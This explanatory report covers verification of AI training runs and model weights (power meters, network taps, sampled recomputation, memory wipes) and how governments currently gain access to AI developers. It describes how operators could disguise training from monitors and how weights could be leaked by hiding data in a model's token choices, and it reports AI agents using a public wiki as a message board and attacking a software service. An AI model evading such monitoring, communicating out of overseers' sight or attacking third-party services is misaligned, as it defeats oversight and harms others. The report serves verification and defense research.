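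A delay before inspectors enter an undeclared site matters most when the site is small. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 1,000 chips would fill 125 servers, which a host could load onto a few trucks within the five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention can allow. Emptying a site of 100,000 chips would mean moving 12,500 servers, and the cooling plant and power lines would still be there when the inspectors arrived.

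### How long a training run takes

A training run can end or move without anyone carrying equipment out of the building. To find how long a run takes in seconds, divide the number of operations by the number of chips multiplied by the effective speed of each chip. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable effective speed is about 40% of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 H100s would take

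10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take 289 days.

Newer chips shorten these times. By Parshall's figures, eight of Nvidia's B200s are as fast as about 18 H100s, so each B200 has an effective speed of about 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Developers who can use less precise 8-bit arithmetic roughly double that speed.

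| Chip and arithmetic | Effective operations per second | 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 chips | 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 29 days | 289 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 13 days | 129 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 days | 64 days |

With a day's notice, an operator could pause any of these runs, save its progress and show the inspectors chips doing permitted work. The pause would lengthen a 29-day run by about 3% and a 13-day run by about 8%. With five days' notice, an operator using 100,000 B200s and 8-bit arithmetic could complete more than three quarters of the run before inspectors entered.

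A lower threshold would leave inspectors even less time. Different proposals would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A run on 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest of these in less than three days.

Unannounced visits would help, but they would have to be frequent. If inspectors arrived on one random day in every 90, they would be present during a 29-day run about 32% of the time, but during a 13-day run only about 14% of the time. In the earlier example, where a cheat gains 1 or loses 4, deterrence requires a 20% chance of detection. The chance of detecting a 13-day run would be lower than that even if a visit during the run always exposed it.

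Inspectors therefore need records of what happened between visits. An operator can rewrite its ordinary logs in minutes, so they are useful to inspectors only if the host made them tamper-evident before anyone suspected a violation. The host could do this by giving inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each record as soon as it is created. The fingerprint need not reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if the operator later changed the record.

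### What a power meter can show

Inspectors can use their own electricity meter to record power use continuously, without access to any software. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use has no such steady rhythm during inference, when chips run a finished model to answer users' requests.

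Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter at the edge of a data center could detect this rhythm. They simulated five-minute recordings of sites where either one training run or inference accounted for 90% of peak AI power use, alongside several smaller jobs. Their detection method, borrowed from sonar, can follow a rhythm that speeds up and slows down. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs when the meter took at least two readings a second. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of the steadiest runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

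They then simulated eight ways in which an operator might disguise training. Only one succeeded, hiding the run in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. With the same increase, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

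These results are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data center, not a real one. A machine with a similar power cycle could set off a false alarm, and a large enough battery could hide the rhythm. At the 0.1% rate, observing 100 sites daily would produce about 37 false alarms a year, so inspectors would need another way to check each one.

Kimpson and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments on real hardware that put the sensors much closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a fast current probe around a chip's power cables and told training from other work with 97% accuracy, which held up against many but not all disguises. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own power and activity readings, reported once a second. Their method was 98.2% accurate, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when an operator disguised the hardest workloads.

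A meter at the edge of the site would show when the host trains models and how long each cycle lasts. Cycle length depends partly on the size of the model and on how the operator divides the work among its chips, so a rival could learn something from it, though far less than from the code. The meter cannot measure how many operations a run has used. Inspectors could estimate a maximum from the number of chips and the hours of training, but they would need other evidence to find out what the chips computed.

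### What network traffic can show

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that would intercept this traffic and check whether it fits the work the operator has declared. Operators could add some versions to existing data centers, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. The traffic can contain the software the chips are running and much of what they compute, so no host would let a rival copy it. The devices would have to analyze it on site and report only whether it matched the declaration.

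Inspectors could avoid reading a data center's network traffic if the amount of traffic were limited. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a group could exchange data quickly, but the group's connection to the outside would be too slow for several groups to train one model together, though fast enough to carry text to and from users. Inspectors could verify the arrangement by looking at the cables and installing cameras, without access to any code. The limit would hinder permitted work that needs to send or receive more data, such as work with models that handle images or video.

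How much a bandwidth limit hinders joint training depends on how low it is. Suppose two groups train a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and must exchange an update of two bytes for each. Sending the update would take about a minute at 25 gigabits a second, the limit in the draft treaty that Parshall examines, and about ten years at five kilobits a second. Parshall finds that the 25-gigabit limit does little to hinder evaders, except those using the smallest clusters. Connections of a few kilobits a second are useless for ordinary joint training, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for isolating data centers that inspectors do not trust.

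### Checking the operator's account

Inspectors could also ask the operator to account for its chips' time, much as nuclear inspectors ask a plant to account for its material. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use 8% of them. To rule out one such run, the operator would have to account convincingly for more than 92% of the year's chip-hours, or more than 96% if the site had B200s instead.

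An operator could fill the gap with false records. To catch this, inspectors could pick some of the declared work at random and have a secure data center repeat it. The operator would supply the code, the data and the state of the model at the start of the sample, and the result should match the operator's records. If false records covered 8% of the chip-hours, 36 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would detect it only if repeating the work exposed the false record, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem because an operator might design code and data to pass the test. Honest work can also give slightly different results when repeated.

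Repeating a developer's work requires its most sensitive information, which Scher and Thiergart think governments might come to guard as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. The secure data center would be designed to report only whether the results matched, but both sides would have to believe that nobody had tampered with its chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that building such a facility could take years of collaboration.

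A 2026 proposal, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, tries to reduce the trust required. Taps would record the traffic, and the operator would keep the records but commit to their contents before inspectors chose some at random to examine. The examination would take place in a closed environment that could release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. Several computers would repeat the calculations and check one another, so neither side would have to trust any single digital component. Both sides would need to trust only analog parts simple enough to inspect. The design still depends on physical inspection, because traffic on any cable the inspectors had not found would go unrecorded.

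### What exists and what is still on paper

The three broadest studies of AI verification are reviews and designs, not experiments. Scher and Thiergart drew on earlier papers and discussions with experts to estimate how soon each method could be ready. They conclude that most methods would need years of research. They estimate that a sealed device to monitor an existing chip would take one to three years, and more secure chips two to five.

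Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The layers are meant to be largely independent. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an almost 88% chance. But a hidden data center would escape all of the first three layers, because inspectors install taps and sensors only at sites they know about. The other three layers could begin with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

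The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, assumed conditions that would make verification harder: training across many sites would work well, developers would soon need far less computation, and agreements would have to cover secret military uses. Under those conditions, it found that states could not verify rules about data center computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They would need new verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides had checked.

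The three studies agree that checking a training run requires technology that is not ready. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford and Baker reports.

| Method | What exists | What is still missing | What the host may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, seals and cameras | Ordinary equipment | A complete register of chips | How many chips it has and of what type |
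| Power meters | Meters, experiments on single chips and simulations of whole sites | Tests at a large working data center | When it trains, and hints about the model |
| Limits on connections | Most of the networking equipment | Limits that hold as training methods change | Very little about its software |
| Network taps | Designs | Suitable devices and a way to analyse the traffic | Code and results, if the device leaks |
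| Repeating samples of work | Research methods | A data center that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, if the data center leaks |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions in current chips | Protection against a state that has the chip in its hands | Anything the chip records, if the system leaks |

Some current chips can produce a signed statement of what software they are running, a process called attestation. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, says that much of this technology exists but that nobody has standardised it, so governments cannot yet refer to it in an agreement.

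Zero-knowledge proofs are further from use. They would let an operator prove a statement about a training run, such as how much computation it used, without revealing anything else. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that regulators now rely on developers' own reports because no technical method exists for verifying how much computation training used. They dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest models.

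The field is still small. About 40 people attended an early workshop on tools for verifying AI treaties, which Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes as the first of its kind. More than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May to discuss sensors, repeated computation and proofs.

### Many small sites and smaller runs

Most of these methods work best when a training run takes place in one large building, but developers are learning to spread training across many. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the computers used to train the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet needed to exchange updates only once every 38 minutes. An operator could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw all of it. The companies might notice if they compared records, but they currently have little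 reason to do so.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which training across separate sites needed only a hundredth of the usual connection speed. It warns that the physical signs of the largest runs could fade within a decade if this trend continues. It also quotes the view that training across sites may not keep up with the best models.

Accounting for chips also becomes harder. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% gap in the records is too small to hide a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten such sites with the same gap would have about 88 million unexplained chip-hours a year, more than the run needs. Inspectors would have to add up the gaps across a country, and perhaps across its allies.

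Spreading a run across many clusters also makes training harder for the evader. Each cluster must hold a full copy of the model in its chips' memory, so a limit on memory forces the operator to use a smaller model and train it for longer. Parshall estimates that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips without the draft treaty's memory limit and about 300 with it. For 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the limit raises the number from about 1,300 to almost 34,000.

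Using more sites also means that more people know about the evasion. Even 130 clusters would need one or two full-time technicians, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice something unusual. Britain and the United States learned of the Soviet biological programme largely from a defector, so informants may be a bigger risk to an evader than any sensor.

Better training methods weaken verification, and adding inspectors would not easily fix this. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 10<sup>25</sup> after two years. By Parshall's figures for 16-chip clusters, inspectors would need nine times as many visits to find the smaller run. An agreement would have to lower its threshold regularly to cover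 the same abilities, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

Developers can make an existing model more capable without another large training run, either by training it further with much less computation or by letting it work longer on each problem. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from these uses of existing models. A perfect record of every large training run would not show them, and to monitor inference, inspectors would have to know where every copy of the model was.

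## What inspectors could find out about model weights

A model's weights are harder to inspect than the training run that produced them, because they are only a file and can be sent elsewhere quickly. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second could send it in 160 seconds. A chemical challenge inspection comes with at least 12 hours' notice, which is enough time to send 270 copies, and a host could send 2,700 in the five days it can take before opening an undeclared site.

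A surprise inspection would not solve the problem, because someone could have taken a copy of the weights months earlier. Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors also could not rely on a register, as they could for chips, because copies of a file are identical and nobody can list all the places where one might be.

No visit can therefore prove that a host has no other copy. Inspectors can still look for evidence of narrower claims:

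- The model a developer has deployed is the one that evaluators tested.
- The weights have not left a particular site.
- The host has deleted the copies on its machines.
- The declared training run produced the model.

### Matching the deployed model to the tested one

The simplest tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, the same kind that could protect an operator's logs. Before the tests, the developer runs the weights file through a public mathematical function that produces a short string, and gives the string to the inspectors. The evaluators repeat the calculation on the file they test, and inspectors can repeat it later on the file in use. If the strings match, the files are the same. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes fingerprints that also let a developer reveal chosen parts of a file later and prove that they belong to it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines*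 (2026) proposes tying signed claims about a model's data and code to the fingerprint of the exact file, so that a developer cannot reuse the claims for another file.

A developer could cheat by altering a few parameters, which would change the fingerprint, and claiming that the copy is an unrelated model. Honest developers also update their models often, so an agreement would have to specify which updates require new tests.

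A host could also show inspectors one file and run another. Inspectors can catch this by checking the model's output. A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the host records the seed, an inspector with a trusted copy of the model can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same text. Small differences remain because rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers.

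*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested this check on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched when the host was honest. When the host secretly used a version compressed to four bits per parameter, the check distinguished it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the smallest changes were hard to detect if the host and the inspector used different types of chips.

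The model a company serves sometimes differs from the one it advertises. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used software tools.

As with repeating samples of training work, both sides would have to trust the checking computer, because it needs a copy of the weights. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

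Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid sharing the weights, but they are slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to size, one pass through a two-trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half.

### Keeping weights inside a site

To show that weights have not left a site, inspectors would have to watch every exit from the start of training. A limit on outgoing data would close the fastest route, but the limit would have to be very low.

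| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | under 3 minutes |
| 25 gigabits a second | 11 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 5 kilobits a second | about 100 years |

The 25-gigabit limit in the draft treaty described earlier would barely delay a copy.

A site that serves users also has to let text out, and someone who controls the server could hide the weights in the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging every request, answer and seed, then having a separate server rerun a random sample. Hiding data changes some of the tokens that the seed prescribes, so a thief who wants to avoid detection can use only the small differences that rounding produces in honest runs.

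On a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's method cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Stealing a two-terabyte model would take more than 400 days, and the model might be out of date by then. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. With a million checks a day, the first rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day and the second would produce 100.

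In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set up the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. Across 250 responses, it raised false alarms for nearly all honest traffic and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. Their own method adds up weaker evidence across many responses. It caught every simulated case of the simpler attack, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

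A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can limit their changes to tokens where two choices were almost tied. At the highest leak rates tested, about 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token, the new method caught every such attack on two models within 250 responses, but fewer than 2% on a third and none on a fourth. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking two terabytes of weights would take roughly 530 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500, so the method protects the weights much better than a key that could unlock an encrypted copy held elsewhere.

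Both studies are about protecting an owner from a thief. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server is honest, that nobody steals the hardware and that data can escape only through the text. In an arms control agreement, the owner itself may want a secret copy, and it controls the building and the staff, so inspectors would also have to search people as they leave.

### Showing that a machine is empty

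A host can prove that it has deleted weights from a particular machine by filling the machine's memory with something else. As samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*, the inspector sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill all its storage. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows only about a millisecond for each answer. The machine cannot recalculate the data that quickly, so correct answers show that it stored the data and had no room left for the weights.

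The method worked on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, wiping more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. From speed tests on larger hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes to stop developers from moving newly trained weights to the servers that run them. By samdorey's estimate, wipes are still about ten times too slow for that.

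All connected machines must be wiped at the same time, or the host could move the file from one to another. Some memory must also hold the software that does the wiping, which the post estimates will take less than a gigabyte or so. If that figure is for each tray, this memory would add up to about two terabytes across 1,900 trays, the size of a two-terabyte file, though the software would occupy much of it.

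Inspectors who witnessed a wipe could confirm only which machines were empty, and when. Even if the wipe was perfect, they could not tell from it whether a drive in another building held a copy of the weights.

### Linking a model to its training run

If inspectors know that a model came from a declared training run, they can rule out undeclared data or extra training. An early method, proof of learning, applies the spot checks described above to snapshots of the weights that the developer saves during training. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have since found ways to forge these records for less than the cost of honest training.

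Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make forgery harder by recording a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, in a signed chain that the developer cannot rewrite. Their system repeats a random 1% of the steps as training proceeds. If a developer cheated in *k* steps, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>,

or 1% for a single step, 63% for 100 steps and 95% for 300. In tests on models with 100 million to two billion parameters, the system detected changes to the training data almost every time if they were large enough to affect the model's behaviour. It made training take at most 19% longer.

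These are good results, but the largest model was a thousandth the size of the one in the copying example. The system also relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge what the program does. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a government could put far more effort into breaking the system.

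A zero-knowledge proof of every step would remove the need for that assumption. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, a light form of further training, takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 29-day run would take about 80 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, would prove only a sample:

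1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the model's design.
2. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while a device on the network independently records the traffic between machines.
3. An auditor picks steps at random.
4. The developer repeats those steps and proves that the results match both sets of records.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers or sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

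Saving weights during training would also create more copies to guard. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the developer would keep the weights from each of the last 100 steps, at about 810 gigabytes each. Near the end of training, these would be 100 almost finished copies of the model.

### How arms control has handled small objects

Arms control has done badly with small, easily hidden items, such as Libya's mustard shells. A virus is a closer parallel to model weights, because a laboratory can grow a new stock from a single vial. At the Soviet institute Vector, only a staff member's slip revealed the work on smallpox.

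The more successful arms control agreements mostly focused on something larger. The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, applied to launchers, which satellites could see, rather than warheads. In South Africa, inspectors could focus on the uranium, because a bomb design is of little use without it.

By the same reasoning, AI inspections should aim mainly at the training run and the site. Inspectors have more than 15,000 times as long to notice a 29-day run as a 160-second copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data center and monitoring the site closely. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers a way to check a site without seeing any weights. It argues that inference naturally splits into separate compartments and that training a leading model does not allow this, so a host could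 show that its work is compartmentalized without revealing the details.

A public release of weights is a different problem. Everyone would know about it without an inspection, but nobody could reverse it.

### The hardware needed to use a copy

A stolen copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or four trillion for a two-trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters. A government that wanted 100,000 copies of that model working at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need 50,000 H100s at the effective chip speed assumed earlier for training. Those chips would use about 80 megawatts with cooling, and satellites have a good chance of finding a site that large.

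Sparse models weaken this argument. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. If the 100,000 copies were equally sparse, they would need only about 1,600 chips and less than three megawatts. The real numbers would be higher because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, but such a site could still be below the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's satellite program began to miss data centers.

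Small-scale use is even harder to detect. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four eight-chip servers could hold the two-terabyte model and draw about as much power as 40 American households. The verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose would not cover so few chips. If a few dozen chips are enough to do serious harm with a model, inspectors would have to stop the first copy from leaving, because they would have little chance of finding it afterwards.

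## How access to AI developers and chips works today

No state has the right to send inspectors into another state's AI data centers. But officials already test unreleased models, demand records from developers and visit the buyers of exported chips.

### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models for their governments. Both depend on developers' consent because neither can order a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

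Testers mainly see how a model behaves. They give it questions and tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help someone write malicious software, and they sometimes use a version with weaker safeguards. They don't normally receive the weights or the training records, so a test can't show how much computation the developer used or whether the developer has another model that it hasn't submitted.

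The tests can still find problems. In 2025 the American testers discovered two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI wanted the testers to succeed, as South Africa wanted nuclear inspectors to succeed when it opened its records to them.

Leading AI developers agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of the big developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

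In September 2026 the American government was the obstacle to access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic had now not submitted a model to the institute for the second time that month. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official also said that the developers were American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

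British testers could presumably use the released models as any customer could, but they lost the chance to find problems before release. The episode shows that a developer's consent may not be enough if its government objects. Withholding the models broke no rule, and a rival such as China could expect less access than Britain, a close American ally.

### How voluntary the American review is

Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Developers can decline to take part, and the agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump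 AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Outsiders can't judge how thorough the review is. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

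Developers may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that wants government contracts or fears new restrictions has reason to agree to a review it could legally decline.

### Auditors that the companies hire

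President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, companies hire the people who check them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord provides for safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*.

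The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by that date to review compliance.

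A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the dated commitments specifies what an auditor may examine or who will read the findings.

Each company also chooses its own auditor. American companies choose their financial auditors too, but a regulator inspects the auditors and can fine or bar them. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the OPCW picks the inspectors. An AI auditor that relies on the company for its fee and its access might hesitate to report something embarrassing. But a company might show an auditor it chose internal systems that it would not show a foreign inspector.

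### The Paris Call

France hosted a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Because of the second condition, a developer that already refuses outside testing could argue that the pledge requires nothing new.

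The Dutch government's text of the Paris Call lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first reports listed six countries and ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The most useful promise for verification may be the governments' commitment to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could produce tips like those from the Soviet defectors, perhaps sooner.

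### What the European Commission can demand

Developers that sell models in the European Union face legal requirements as well as voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This is one of the closest rules in force to a declaration of a training run. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models.

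Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the new powers, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or giving a misleading answer, even if the model itself breaks no rule. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model in the EU or order its recall, usually after a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer binding commitments.

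A refusal is always detected, unlike hidden cheating, but the fine may not deter it. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. A company might refuse and pay if its secret were worth more than that, though it would also risk losing European customers.

The Commission's AI Office quickly used Article 91, sending the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Developers whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions.

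The requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one, and there is no public sign that it has compelled access to a model under Article 92. By 10 September, however, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers may grant access informally partly because the Commission could demand it, which is the effect defenders of challenge inspections hope for, but no published record shows that this was the reason.

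The Commission also depends heavily on what developers report. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman would not say when it arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks, and the act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 11 September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. A regulator has to suspect an unreported incident before it can ask about it, just as inspectors have to suspect an undeclared site before they can ask to visit it.

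The act also has larger gaps. Neither article lets officials enter a data center. The act excludes models used only for military purposes and largely leaves out models that a developer never offers in Europe. An agreement between rival governments would probably need to cover both kinds of model.

### State laws and federal subpoenas

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest must publish their safety plans and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

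Under this law California receives reports but gets no special right to test a model or visit a laboratory. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, but also relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Scott Singer and colleagues on putting California's law into practice, takes its title from the arms control slogan. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification, although its protections for whistleblowers could help officials discover false reports.

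The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

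A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order can be held in contempt. Lying under oath or destroying evidence can lead to criminal charges. The IAEA had nothing comparable when North Korea turned its inspectors away in 1993.

The FTC can also bring cases against companies that mislead consumers by breaking public promises, as it has done with privacy promises. That could make a voluntary safety pledge partly enforceable, depending on what the company told its customers.

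| Arrangement | Who may ask | What they can see | Who can refuse | Cost of refusal | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing agreements | British and American institutes | How a model behaves, often before release | The developer, sometimes at its government's request | No legal penalty | Regular, with some delays |
| US review before release | American agencies | Covered models, up to 30 days early | The developer | No legal penalty | Framework unpublished as of September |
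| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Not settled by the dated commitments | The company | Mostly reputational | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Paris Call | Independent evaluators | Models, "where appropriate" | The developer | Mostly reputational | No known test that it prompted |
| EU Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and information | No one covered by the act | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | More than 30 developers asked |
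| EU Article 92 | European Commission | The model, including source code | No one covered by the act | The same fine, and possible limits on sales | No public use |
| California's SB 53 | The state, which receives reports | Safety plans, incidents and risk summaries | No one covered by the law | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| FTC demands | The FTC | Documents and sworn testimony | No one, unless the FTC or a court limits the demand | Court order, then contempt | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |

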